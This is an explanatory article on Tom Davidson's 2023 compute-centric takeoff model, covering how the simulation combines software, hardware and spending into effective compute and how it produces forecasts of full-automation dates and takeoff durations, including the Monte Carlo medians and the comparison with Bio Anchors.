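# Arrival dates and takeoff durations in Open Philanthropy's 2023 compute-centric takeoff model

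## What the model measures and how it produces a date

The Full Takeoff Model is a computer simulation of how spending on artificial intelligence, technical progress in the field and the automation of work drive one another. Tom Davidson designed it at Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, and the research organisation Epoch AI wrote the code. Davidson posted a draft of the accompanying report in January 2023 and published the report in June. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work to being able to do all of it. Each run of the simulation produces the year in which AI could first do all of this work and the number of years since it could first do a fifth. In the main set of runs, the median year was 2043 and the median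 duration was about three years.

"Takeoff" usually means the period when AI goes from useful to transformative, but writers define its start and end differently. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* measures it from human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. Davidson measures an earlier period, from AI that is below human level but already hugely important to roughly human-level AI, because he thinks people disagree more about it.

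### The milestones at 20 and 100 percent

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. This includes nearly all office work and, in an example from the full-length *Takeoff speeds report*, much of a plumber's visit: seeing and hearing the problem, choosing a plan, and deciding from second to second what to do next.

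To count tasks as percentages, Davidson weights each task by its share of all the money people earned in 2020. If the world's workers earned 2 percent of their pay that year by writing emails, then AI that could write all the emails would raise the count by two percentage points. The weights stay at their 2020 values for the whole simulation. This matters because automation makes a task cheap, and a cheap task shrinks as a share of the economy. A reviewer of the draft pointed out in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that the choice of base year can also distort the weights, since software had already made translation so cheap that its recent value may be artificially low. The reviewer suggested redoing the analysis with weights from 2000 or 2010 to see how much depended on the year.

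In the definitions, AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would find it profitable to do the necessary engineering and rearrange their workflows, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. AI that could do the task in principle, but only after a decade of reorganising the workplace, doesn't count.

An AI can be able to perform a task without having automated it. If an AI can perform half of all cognitive tasks but the world has only enough computer chips to run one copy, it has automated almost nothing. To automate email writing, the copies must together write more emails than people did before, and of similar quality. They must write even more if workers whose other tasks were automated have since moved into email writing. Davidson reserves "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for AI that can readily *perform* all cognitive tasks. The model's final milestone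 is stricter, since it also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does them.

This extra condition makes little difference in most runs. If training the first AGI takes an enormous amount of computation, the world already has enough chips to run a vast number of copies by the time anyone can afford the training. If the training requirement is low, the world has fewer chips when training becomes affordable, and waiting for more can cause a significant delay.

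Neither milestone requires anyone to deploy the AI. With a full-automation date of 2043, offices could still be full of people that year if regulation or caution had prevented deployment. Davidson calls what he measures capabilities takeoff and distinguishes it from impact takeoff, the speed at which the world changes. He thinks impact takeoff is probably more important but harder to forecast.

The model starts measuring takeoff when AI could do 20 percent of the work, a threshold Davidson admits is fairly arbitrary. A few one-off successes, such as automated driving, could meet a 5 percent threshold, while a 50 percent threshold would start the measurement too late, since AI might already be transforming the economy by then. The 20 percent figure has a rough economic meaning. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it goes to human labour, so AI that could do 20 percent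 of the work could add roughly $10 trillion a year. In his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson responds to the objection that the starting point is arbitrary by counting backwards from full automation and reporting how fast hardware, software and world output are growing one, two, five and ten years before it. This avoids the arbitrary starting point but no longer summarises takeoff in a single number.

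### Effective compute

The model's central idea comes from Bio Anchors, a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI by comparing AI training with computation in biological systems. Cotra estimated how many FLOP (arithmetic operations on a computer) it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, and gave her estimate as a very wide probability distribution. Davidson uses that distribution but shifts it up by a factor of ten, because AI that can do every cognitive task is probably harder to build than AI that merely transforms the economy.

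The AGI training requirement is the amount of computation that would have let AI experts in 2020 train AGI, if they had also had two to five years to experiment. The amount is far beyond anything that existed at the time. Davidson's framework assumes that some such amount exists and that later discoveries only reduce it.

Better algorithms then work like extra chips. If a FLOP spent with 2025 algorithms achieves as much as ten FLOP spent with 2020 algorithms, the model counts it as ten. This is effective compute, and for the largest training run in the world at any moment it is a product:

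effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Software here means the efficiency of the algorithms compared with 2020. FLOP per dollar measures the hardware. When quantities multiply, their growth rates (under continuous compounding) add, so:

growth of effective compute = growth of software + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of spending

An example in the *Takeoff speeds report* shows how the model produces a forecast. Spending grows at 30 percent a year, FLOP per dollar at 40 percent and software at 40 percent. These rates add up to 110 percent, so under continuous compounding, effective compute roughly triples every year. If some weaker AI needs 1e30 FLOP (a one followed by thirty zeros) and AGI needs 1e36, the effective compute of the largest run must grow a millionfold to get from one to the other, which takes about 13 years at that rate.

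Davidson calls the distance the effective FLOP gap. In the model itself, it runs from AI that can readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can readily perform all of them, and his best guess is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude. Takeoff duration is roughly this distance divided by the speed of crossing it. Davidson uses a simulation because that speed changes along the way.

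The reviewer of the draft thought the multiplication itself was wrong. In measurements the reviewer cites from Droppo and Elibol (2021), the advantage of transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, over the older LSTM kind grew with the size of the training run, roughly as compute to the power 0.18, instead of staying a fixed multiple. A multiplier estimated on runs of 1e24 FLOP, about the largest of the day, would therefore understate the gain from this single change of architecture by a factor of around 150 at 1e36 FLOP. If future improvements behave the same way, the model's dates are too late. But the calculation uses only one pair of architectures and extrapolates over twelve orders of magnitude, so it is hard to say how much correction it justifies.

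### One step of the simulation

In Bio Anchors, algorithms and hardware improve at steady exponential rates whatever happens in the economy. In Davidson's model, progress depends on how much research the world pays for, and AI that falls short of AGI can do some of that research. Davidson sets out these two large changes in the post announcing the draft, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*.

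At each time step, the program multiplies the three factors above to get the effective compute of the largest training run, then uses the result to calculate the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. Davidson sets the amounts of effective compute at which this share reaches 20 percent and 100 percent, and a curve gives the values in between. He explains this with an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which rising water covers a landscape of tasks. Arithmetic and chess were submerged long ago, while science and art are still on high ground. Effective compute sets the water level, and the effective FLOP gap is the rise needed to go from covering 20 percent of the land to covering all of it. The program also tracks how much compute is available for running AI, which it uses to calculate how many of those tasks AI could automate.

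The model also uses production functions, which are formulas from growth economics that calculate output from inputs. Epoch's mathematical account, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, describes the model's three functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. The inputs to each are capital (machines and equipment), human labour, effective compute, the current level of automation and a general productivity term. The treatment of automation builds on earlier economic work, including a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones.

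The functions determine how much output rises when AI can do some tasks but not others. Suppose AI automates half the tasks. Workers move to the other half, so each of those tasks gets twice the labour, and output doubles if AI matches that increase on its own half. AI can also exceed it, because there can be far more AI copies than workers they replaced. The extra gain depends on how much the human tasks limit output, and it stays bounded as long as people still have to do some of the tasks. On Davidson's preferred setting, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks would raise output by a further factor of four, to eight times its original level. For 20 percent automation, the same reasoning gives a boost of between about 1.25 and 2 times.

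Even with full automation, capital limits output and research progress, because the model assigns it a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can do. Davidson makes what he calls a wild guess that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment would raise world output about sixfold and progress in hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the limiting capital is the chips needed for experiments.

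Davidson models how research becomes progress using what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model. Each further doubling in the quality of hardware or software takes more research than the previous one, so progress slows unless research keeps growing. He fits the rate of diminishing returns to past data. The model multiplies human effort by the productivity gain from automation, so if investment doubles the people and equipment in chip research and AI doubles what they get done, the research input rises fourfold.

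Each step's results feed into the next. Better software and cheaper chips directly raise two of the three factors. A faster-growing economy raises the third, spending on the largest training run, because the model ties training budgets to world output. If output growth rises from 3 to 7 percent a year, growth in that spending also rises by four percentage points. The program then multiplies the three factors again, which gives a larger run and a higher share of tasks. The full-automation date is the year in which the share reaches 100 percent, and the takeoff duration is the number of years it takes to get there from 20 percent.

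The program counts automation in research separately from automation in the wider economy. Davidson assumes that AI research is somewhat easier for AI to automate, so by the time AI could do 20 percent of the world's tasks, it might be doing 40 percent of research tasks. Progress is therefore already faster at the 20 percent mark, where the measured takeoff begins.

Because of the loop, shrinking the gap while holding the AGI training requirement fixed shortens takeoff but makes the full-automation date later. With a small gap, AI good enough to speed up research appears only shortly before AGI, so people have to make most of the progress towards AGI without its help. This result regularly confuses people, and the reviewer asked Davidson to flag it wherever it came up.

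The model also has an option that lets extra computation on each task substitute for training. AI often does better when it can compute for longer on a task, for instance by generating many answers and picking the best. A less heavily trained AI might therefore match AGI by computing for longer, so full automation could arrive before any training run reaches the AGI requirement. This trade-off was switched off in the draft the reviewer examined. The reviewer wanted it on because the results were very sensitive to it and developers would surely use it.

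### Wake-up

Davidson does not model the incentives of firms or governments, or their decisions about whether to invest. He describes what he uses instead as "hacky assumptions". Spending grows at one set of rates until AI could readily automate a certain share of cognitive tasks, and at a faster set afterwards. He calls this switch "wake-up", and in his preferred settings it happens when the share reaches 6 percent.

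By the arithmetic used above for 20 percent, 6 percent automation is worth about $3 trillion a year. When Davidson was writing, investment in AI hardware and software was in the tens of billions. He thinks that once investors and governments grasp the size of this gap, they will invest heavily.

After wake-up, the people and equipment in hardware research grow at about 17 percent a year, up from 4 percent, and the labour in software research grows at 25 percent, up from 20 percent. World spending on AI chips doubles about every three years. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run changes most abruptly, roughly tripling every year until it hits a cap. The tripling can't last long, but if the effective FLOP gap is small, it can be enough on its own to cover most of the gap.

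Davidson says he judged these rates by eye, using precedents for an industry meeting sudden, very large demand. For chip spending, he looked at recent semiconductor revenue, the time it takes to build a factory and the expansion of munitions production in wartime. For hardware research, his comparisons include American defence and space research after the Second World War. The single threshold is cruder than the rates, because real investors don't all react at the same time, and the money could arrive well before AI can do 6 percent of tasks.

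### The playground

Epoch also put the model on a public website, with a playground where anyone can replace Davidson's inputs with their own and rerun the simulation. The inputs include the AGI training requirement, the effective FLOP gap, the growth of investment, the returns to research and the strength of the bottlenecks. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the playground returns graphs of the main variables over time and tables summarising the results. It also gives Davidson's reasons for his preferred values.

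The playground takes one value for each input and simulates one future. To estimate the spread of possible dates, Epoch ran a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The website presents that analysis, a second one that assumes lower training requirements, a test of which inputs matter most and a side-by-side comparison of scenarios. Readers can also download the code from Epoch AI's public repository, *Full Takeoff Model*. It includes instructions for running the model on a spreadsheet of their own inputs, or for varying one input among its conservative, best-guess and aggressive values while holding the others fixed.

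The reviewer thought the simulation was the project's main product and urged Davidson to present his conclusions as what the model gives for particular inputs. That seems right. The reviewer also compared using the model to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity, but still thought it was a useful baseline that people could criticise and check against events. The baseline figures differ between documents. The website's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median date of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years, while Davidson's report gives 2043 and 2.9 years.

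## The best-guess run and its date of 2044

The best-guess run sets every input to Davidson's preferred value. AI can perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks once the largest training run reaches 1e32 effective FLOP, and all of them at 1e36, so the effective FLOP gap is four orders of magnitude (OOMs). The run reaches full automation in 2044. Takeoff lasts about five years, which puts the 20 percent mark at around 2039. The three-year median takeoff comes from the Monte Carlo run, where the inputs vary.

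The largest publicly known training run in mid-2022 used about 3e24 FLOP. The simulation therefore has to cover more than seven OOMs before the measured takeoff begins, at an average of roughly 0.4 OOMs a year. It covers the last four OOMs at about 0.8 OOMs a year.

Davidson reached the five-year figure in stages. A simple calculation using only human spending and research gives about eight years. The full simulation without AI automation gives about twelve, and adding automation reduces this to five.

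### The two thresholds

Davidson gets the 1e36 figure by multiplying the Bio Anchors median for transformative AI, 1e35, by ten. He has no comparable source for the 1e32 figure, and gets it by dividing 1e36 by his estimate of the gap, which rests on several kinds of weak, conflicting evidence.

Evidence from language models suggests a gap of about five OOMs. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took about 300 times as much effective compute to train as its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson guesses that once AI can do a fifth of all tasks, it would take about two more jumps of that size to do the rest. He also uses Lukas Finnveden's extrapolations, in which successors of GPT-3 master the easiest language benchmarks about four OOMs before the hardest. Davidson expects a wider gap for the economy because paid work is more varied than a set of benchmarks.

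Evidence from brain size suggests a smaller gap. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates from studies of brain volume and IQ that a 10 percent increase in brain size adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase takes about 24 such steps, which add roughly 110 points, the difference between an IQ of 45 and one of 155. Davidson thinks this would be enough to cross the gap. If training compute grows with the square of a model's size, a model ten times larger takes 100 times as much compute to train, so the gap would be two OOMs.

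This calculation extrapolates a correlation among living people far beyond the range of the data. It also treats ability as a single quantity, while AI is usually much better at some tasks than at others. Davidson's own counterexample is the calculator, which can multiply seven-digit numbers even though a person with an IQ of 45 can't do so in their head. If AI's strengths are this uneven, quite limited systems could take over some tasks long before others, and the gap would be wide.

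Firms may struggle to fit AI into one part of a job. AI would then do little of the economy's work until it could do nearly all of it, and the gap would be small. But some tasks may require training in which the AI works for months before anyone can tell whether it did well, which would widen the gap. If 20 percent of tasks need only short exercises and the rest need long ones, the gap could exceed five OOMs.

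Davidson settles on a gap of four orders of magnitude (OOMs) and considers anything from about one to eight plausible. He favours two to three OOMs if training AGI takes only 1e30 FLOP, and five to six if it takes 1e38 or more.

### Eight years from human effort alone

The first calculation assumes that wake-up has happened by the time AI can do 20 percent of tasks. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the trigger as AI that looks exciting in rigged demos and persuades investors to pay for larger training runs. According to the summary, this was still speculation when Davidson released the draft in January 2023.

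The sum uses four growth rates because Davidson splits spending on the largest run into world spending on AI chips and the share of those chips the run uses. The rates are continuous, so they can be added, and a total of 230 percent a year would be one order of magnitude (OOM) a year.

| Factor | Growth after wake-up | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on AI chips | 22% a year | about 3 years |
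| Share of chips used in the largest run | about 75% a year, until it hits a cap | about 11 months |
| FLOP per dollar | about 25% a year at first, eventually up to 88% | about 3 years at first, eventually 9 months |
| Software | 31% a year | about 2.2 years |

The *Takeoff speeds report* averages the midpoints of three ranges to get 22 percent annual growth in chip spending. Revenue growth at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, suggests 15 to 30 percent, wartime munitions production suggests 20 to 30 percent, and the time it takes to build a chip factory suggests 10 to 25 percent. Davidson would be surprised by a figure below 10 or above 40 percent. He ignores price rises, so the 22 percent is meant to describe how fast factories can increase chip output.

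The hardware figure is based on data from 2006 to 2022, when cumulative semiconductor research grew by about 5.4 percent a year and the FLOP per dollar of graphics processors (the chips used for most AI training) grew by about 28 percent. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore went with 5.2 doublings in FLOP per dollar. After wake-up, annual research grows at 17 percent, so the hardware figure is 5.2 times 17, or about 88 percent.

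It takes more than a decade to get near 88 percent, though. The cumulative total includes all past research, so it responds slowly when the annual amount starts growing faster. Its growth rate passes 10 percent only after about eight years. The resulting forecast feels a little slow to Davidson, since companies might more than double their research budgets in one jump, but he doubts that the field could use that much money well at once.

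The software figure is less certain. An OpenAI study of image recognition found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020, which means efficiency grew by 52 percent a year. Research inputs in the same field grew by about 20 percent a year, so each doubling of research gave roughly 2.5 doublings of efficiency. Davidson halves this to 1.25, a judgment that follows Cotra's argument that researchers get quick feedback on image recognition and would progress more slowly on something nobody has built before. With research growing at 25 percent a year, efficiency grows at the 31 percent shown in the table. Without the halving, AGI would arrive about three years earlier, according to the *Takeoff speeds report*.

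At first, the four rates add up to about 153 percent, or just under 0.7 OOMs a year. Once the share of chips hits its cap, the remaining three give a little over 0.3, rising as hardware research accelerates. Davidson uses 0.4 for this later period. He assumes the growing share covers one of the four OOMs, so the other factors have to cover three:

3 OOMs ÷ 0.4 OOMs a year ≈ 8 years

He says the share will triple every year, but he gives a growth rate of 72 percent, which is only a doubling. Tripling would be 110 percent, a figure that also appears in the *Takeoff speeds report*. The discrepancy hardly affects the eight years, because the share supplies one OOM in total however quickly it grows, but it would matter a great deal for a gap of one or two OOMs.

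The size of that contribution matters more. The *Takeoff speeds report* starts from an estimate by Drew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that the world's separate graphics processors could perform about 2e28 FLOP in a year. Davidson thinks one training run could use at most a tenth of that, or 2e27 FLOP, which was about three OOMs above the largest run of 2022. He then expects spending on the largest run to grow 400-fold by 2030 and the world's total FLOP only about fivefold. This would use up roughly two of the three OOMs, leaving one. By the same calculation, takeoff would last five years if two OOMs were still available when it began, and ten if none were. Davidson says the estimate of the world's chips could easily be off by a factor of ten, which alone could shift the eight years by two or three in either direction.

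### Twelve years in the full simulation

Without AI automation, the full simulation takes about 12 years to cross the same gap. In the simple sum, the factors respond almost immediately when investment rises, while the simulation includes several delays.

A training run uses chips that companies have bought over several years, so when factories increase their annual output, the total stock takes time to catch up. The model can also include a delay between designing a better chip and manufacturing it.

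Another delay comes from researchers duplicating each other's work. Doubling the number of people in a field less than doubles its progress in that year, and economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, steady growth in research produces steady growth in FLOP per dollar according to

growth of FLOP per dollar = λ × r × growth of research

where r is the return to research and λ is below one if researchers duplicate work. The historical data fix only the product of λ and r, at about 5.2. If there is more duplication than Davidson assumes, the return r must have been higher to produce the progress that actually happened, and the two changes cancel out in the long run. But when research suddenly starts growing faster, a lower λ lengthens the wait before hardware follows, which makes takeoff longer.

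In the simulation, returns also fall as hardware and software approach their physical limits. Davidson finds that this has little effect on the results as long as the hardware limit is at least 1e25 FLOP per dollar.

He doesn't say how many of the four extra years come from each of these features. The 12-year figure is also approximate. An appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report* gives 14.0 years for the same scenario without automation, and 12.5 years if the percentages refer to research tasks instead of tasks in the whole economy.

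### Five years with automation

Automation more than halves the duration. Suppose AI takes over a share x of the tasks that go into research or into producing goods. Ignoring machines and equipment, Davidson puts the immediate gain between two limits:

smallest gain = 1/(1 − x)

largest gain = 1/(1 − x)^(1 + 1/(−ρ))

The number ρ (rho) measures how well plentiful work on one task can make up for scarce work on another. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3, so the largest gain is 1/(1 − x)^3.

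Both limits follow from the kind of production function he uses, which economists call CES, for constant elasticity of substitution. Let a be the amount of AI work on each automated task and h the amount of human work on each remaining one, counted so that every task received one unit before automation. Then

output = [x·a^ρ + (1 − x)·h^ρ]^(1/ρ)

All the workers move to the remaining tasks, so h is 1/(1 − x). If AI only matches this amount on its own tasks, a equals h and output also rises to 1/(1 − x). If AI work is unlimited, the first term goes to zero because ρ is negative, leaving (1 − x)^(1/ρ) × h. At ρ = −0.5, this is 1/(1 − x)^2 × 1/(1 − x), or 1/(1 − x)^3.

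With half the tasks automated, the lower limit is 1/0.5 = 2 and the upper limit is 1/0.5^3 = 8. At 75 percent they are 4 and 64, and at 90 percent they are 10 and 1,000. Most of the gain therefore comes late, when people are concentrated on the last few tasks. A more negative ρ brings the upper limit down towards the lower one, because the remaining human tasks then hold back everything else.

Where a run falls between the limits depends on how many copies of the AI are working. Davidson expects many copies to work on research, because after wake-up the share of the world's computing power used to run AI on software research rises quickly to about 20 percent. The formula describes only the immediate gain in annual progress. Part of that gain fades because faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner.

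The *Takeoff speeds report* also works out when AI's contribution overtakes that of growing human investment. It uses a simpler version of the model that leaves out the bottlenecks between tasks. Effective compute in this version grows at about 100 percent a year, so if AI does a share f of software research, it adds f × 100 percent to the growth of research input. Human input grows at 25 percent, so AI's contribution overtakes it at f = 0.25. In hardware research, people or AI do 70 percent of the work and equipment does the rest, so AI adds 0.7 × f × 100 percent, which overtakes the 17 percent growth of human investment at about the same point. In the wider economy, equipment does half the work, and AI's contribution overtakes the 22 percent growth in chip spending only at f = 0.45. Davidson expects the bottlenecks to raise these thresholds somewhat, and suggests that about 0.35 is more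 realistic for software.

This explains much of the acceleration during takeoff. If AI is already doing 40 percent of research tasks when the measured takeoff begins, on these figures it adds more to research growth than rising human investment does. Better software also lets the same chips run more copies of the AI, which increases the work done on tasks it has already automated.

The appendix that gives a takeoff of 14.0 years without automation gives 5.0 years with it. Davidson estimates that overall, automation makes takeoff about 2.5 times faster, but the effect varies a lot between his scenarios. With conservative inputs, it shortens takeoff from 46.5 years to 27.0, a factor of 1.7. In a scenario with short timelines and otherwise best-guess inputs, it shortens takeoff from 16.5 years to 3.7, a factor of about 4.5. The five-year figure therefore depends heavily on how much AI can speed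 up research before it can do all of it.

### The same requirements in Bio Anchors

Davidson compares the model's dates with those of Bio Anchors at three training requirements. The last column below is the difference between the two dates.

| AGI training requirement | Effective FLOP gap | Bio Anchors: transformative AI | Full Takeoff Model: full automation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 FLOP | 3 OOMs | 2043 | 2038 | 5 years |
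| 1e36 FLOP | 4 OOMs | 2050 | 2044 | 6 years |
| 1e39 FLOP | 6 OOMs | 2062 | 2050 | 12 years |

Davidson's table lists the last difference as eight years, which doesn't match the dates beside it. Either the eight or one of the dates must be wrong.

Bio Anchors forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster. Davidson's model forecasts full automation, which is a harder target, and still gives an earlier date, so he says the forecasts differ by more than the table suggests.

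He gives two main reasons for the earlier dates. The larger one, which accounts for about six years, is the speed-up from AI that falls short of AGI. Bio Anchors leaves out this speed-up.

Spending is the other reason, and it accounts for about two years. In Bio Anchors, spending on the largest training run doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1 percent of American GDP, roughly $200 billion, and then grows at only 3 percent a year. In Davidson's model, spending keeps doubling about every three years until it reaches around 1 percent of world GDP, and the simulation usually reaches AGI before then. A few years after wake-up, the largest run also uses about a tenth of the world's computing power.

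These two effects add up to eight years, but the dates in the 1e36 row are only six years apart. Davidson mentions that the model also includes factors that delay AGI relative to Bio Anchors, and slower hardware progress is probably one of them. Bio Anchors assumes that FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, whereas in Davidson's fitted relationship its growth slows through the 2020s because growth in semiconductor research has slowed.

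The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training requirement, because the gap also widens from three to six orders of magnitude down the table. A wider gap brings useful AI research assistants earlier relative to AGI, and Davidson says the differences are very sensitive to this. The widening gap helps explain why a millionfold increase in the requirement delays the model's date by only 12 years, compared with 19 in Bio Anchors.

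Both columns use the same training requirements, so they are not independent estimates, even though they roughly agree on the middle of the century. If 1e36 is badly wrong, both dates in that row are wrong too. The table is better evidence of how much Davidson's treatment of investment and automation changes a forecast once the requirement is fixed.

### Trading training for thinking time

The runtime trade-off lets extra computation on each task substitute for training. Including it would bring the best-guess date forward by about another five years, from 2044 to around 2039. As evidence that the substitution works, Davidson cites an OpenAI result on mathematics problems, in which generating 100 solutions and picking the best improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger.

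This could matter a great deal by the time anyone can train AGI, because so much computing power would be available to run it. Davidson's best guess is that running one AGI takes 1e16 FLOP per second with 2020 algorithms. With some further assumptions, a world able to do a 1e36 FLOP training run could run about 10 trillion AGIs. Only tens of thousands of people work on software for the most advanced AI, so the world would have far more AGIs than it needed to replace them. It could use the excess computing power before AGI is trained, by giving a weaker AI much more time on each task.

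In one of Davidson's examples, a developer trains an AI with 1e34 FLOP, a hundredth of the AGI requirement. At that point, the world has enough computing power to run 100 billion full AGIs. Using all of it to run the weaker AI would perhaps produce the output of one billion AGIs, a hundredth as much, but still far more than enough to automate software research.

It's uncertain how much extra thinking time would make up for less training. Elsewhere Davidson suggests that an AI trained with a tenth of the required compute might need 100 times as long to think, a much less favourable trade-off than the one in the example. Generating many answers also helps most where someone can recognise the right one, as in mathematics. It's less clear how much it would help with tasks where it takes months to tell good work from bad. Davidson thinks the trade-off could reduce the training compute needed for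 full automation by one to three OOMs, possibly more. At the best-guess run's pace before takeoff, about 0.4 OOMs a year, a two-OOM reduction across all tasks would save five years, which fits the effect he reports.

The published date of 2044 almost certainly leaves out the trade-off, although Davidson never says so directly. He introduces the trade-off after the comparison with Bio Anchors and says that including it shortens best-guess timelines by about five years. He also omits it from his list of the main reasons his dates are earlier than those of Bio Anchors, where a five-year effect would have ranked second. He does list it when he explains why the Monte Carlo median is earlier than the Bio Anchors median.

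It is unclear from his summary whether the playground's default settings include the trade-off. If the playground gives a date several years before 2044, this setting is the first thing to check, because it could account for the whole difference.

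## The main Monte Carlo run and its median of 2043

Most of the inputs to the best-guess run are guesses, and some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. The Monte Carlo run therefore simulates 10,000 futures, each with its own randomly drawn inputs. Half of them reach full automation by 2043.3, and the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years.

### How the program draws the inputs

According to the footnotes to the report on Open Philanthropy's site, the program samples nearly every input from a range set by Davidson's conservative, best-guess and aggressive values. Half of the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and the other half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half the distribution is log-uniform, which means that intervals with the same ratio between their endpoints are equally likely. If an input had a conservative value of 1, a best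 guess of 10 and an aggressive value of 1,000, half of the draws would fall between 1 and 10, a quarter between 10 and 100, and a quarter between 100 and 1,000. The best guess is therefore the median before any redrawing, and no draw ever falls outside the stated range.

The AGI training requirement is the one exception. The program draws it from the Bio Anchors distribution, shifted up by a factor of ten. Bio Anchors gives a 10 percent probability that AGI needs more computation than evolution used to produce human intelligence, and Davidson cuts this to 4 percent. Assuming that no simulation with such a high requirement reaches full automation by 2100, restoring the 10 percent probability would lower the chance of full automation by then from 89 to about 83 percent.

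Some of the inputs are correlated. If a simulation draws fast growth in investment in software research, it will probably draw fast growth in investment in hardware research too. The AGI training requirement and the effective FLOP gap are more weakly correlated, because needing to train on tasks that take months would raise both. Investment also tends to grow faster when the training requirement is low, because spending starts from a lower base.

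Davidson thinks he made these correlations too strong. Strong correlations make the results more extreme, because a simulation with one fast input tends to have several. The limits on each input's range make the results less extreme, because they rule out values he might consider unlikely but possible. He doesn't estimate which error is larger.

### The redraw rule

Some combinations of inputs contradict what AI could do when Davidson built the model. Suppose a simulation draws an AGI training requirement of 1e30 FLOP, and a gap of six orders of magnitude (OOMs) between that and the requirement for AI that can perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks. A training run of 1e24 FLOP would then be enough to reach 20 percent. The largest known run as of mid-2022 had used about 3e24 FLOP, so AI should have been able to perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks by then.

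The program rejects any set of inputs that implies AI can already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or more than 5 percent of AI research and development, and redraws until a set passes. Davidson thinks AI was still below the 1 percent threshold because of its market value. Automating 1 percent of cognitive tasks would add about $0.5 trillion a year to world output, while estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion.

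The redraw changes every input except the AGI training requirement. Cotra had already reduced the probability of low requirements because nobody seemed close to training transformative AI, so rejecting low requirements here would count the same evidence twice. A simulation that draws a requirement of 1e30 therefore keeps it, and usually needs a narrower gap to pass. With a requirement of 1e38, even a gap of eight OOMs puts the 20 percent threshold at 1e30, far above any existing training run, so a wide gap can still pass. The rule removes mostly wide gaps, which lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

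This brings the median takeoff down to about four years, from five in the best-guess run. Davidson attributes the remaining drop, from four years to three, to simulations in which AI research is much easier to automate than the wider economy.

### The dates and durations

The table gives the arrival date and two measures of takeoff duration. The last column uses only the cognitive tasks in software and hardware research.

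| Percentile | Full-automation date | Takeoff, whole economy (years) | Takeoff, AI research tasks (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2025.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 10th | 2029.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 20th | 2032.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 50th | 2043.3 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 80th | 2070.3 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| 99th | 2100 or later | 28 | 30.7 |

The middle 60 percent of simulations reach full automation between 2032.7 and 2070.3, a range of nearly 38 years. About 89 percent of all simulations do so before 2100. The median of 2043 is therefore a weak guide to the actual year, even for someone who accepts the model and all of Davidson's ranges.

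Most takeoffs are short, but a few very long ones raise the mean to 5.1 years. About 15 percent take less than a year. In most of these, the gap is narrow and the largest training run can still grow quickly by using more of the world's existing AI chips.

Takeoff takes longer when measured on AI research tasks, with a median of 4.3 years, compared with 2.9 for the whole economy. This is because easier automation of research moves the start of the measured period earlier by more than it moves the end. The median date for 20 percent automation is 2036.7 for research tasks and 2038.3 for the whole economy, while the median dates for 100 percent are 2042.9 and 2043.3. The research measure includes the early period when AI is only beginning to speed up its own development, which may be largely over when the measure for the whole economy starts.

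The duration percentiles exclude the approximately 11 percent of simulations that don't reach full automation by 2100. For example, a simulation in which AI could do 20 percent of tasks in 2088 and needed 20 more years to do the rest would appear as "2100 or later" in the date column but would be missing from the duration columns. The excluded simulations probably include many of the slowest takeoffs, so the 90th percentile for all simulations is likely higher than 12.5 years.

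### Why the median dates are five years apart

The median date for 20 percent automation is 2038.3 and the median for 100 percent is 2043.3. These dates are five years apart, but the median takeoff lasts only 2.9 years. The figures are consistent because the program calculates each quantity's percentiles separately, so the three medians can come from three different simulations.

A set of three simulations is enough to show the effect:

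| Simulation | 20 percent automation | Duration | 100 percent automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2034 | 12 years | 2046 |
| B | 2038 | 3 years | 2041 |
| C | 2042 | 2 years | 2044 |

The median start is 2038, the median finish is 2044 and the median duration is three years. Simulation A starts first and finishes last, which moves the median finish later. The median duration would still be three years if Simulation A took 30 years instead of 12.

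Long takeoffs can therefore widen the gap between the median dates without changing the median duration much. If starting dates were evenly distributed and unrelated to durations, the gap would equal the mean duration. The actual mean is 5.1 years, very close to the five-year gap. The match is partly luck, since neither condition holds exactly, and simulations that don't finish by 2100 count towards the dates but not the durations. It would still be wrong to treat the five years between 2038 and 2043 as the typical takeoff duration, or to add three years to 2038 to get the median date of full automation.

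### The last ten years before full automation

The table shows the acceleration, counting backwards from full automation. It gives median doubling times in years, and Davidson again calculates each median separately.

| Quantity | 10 years before | 5 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Software | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
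| World output | 21.1 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

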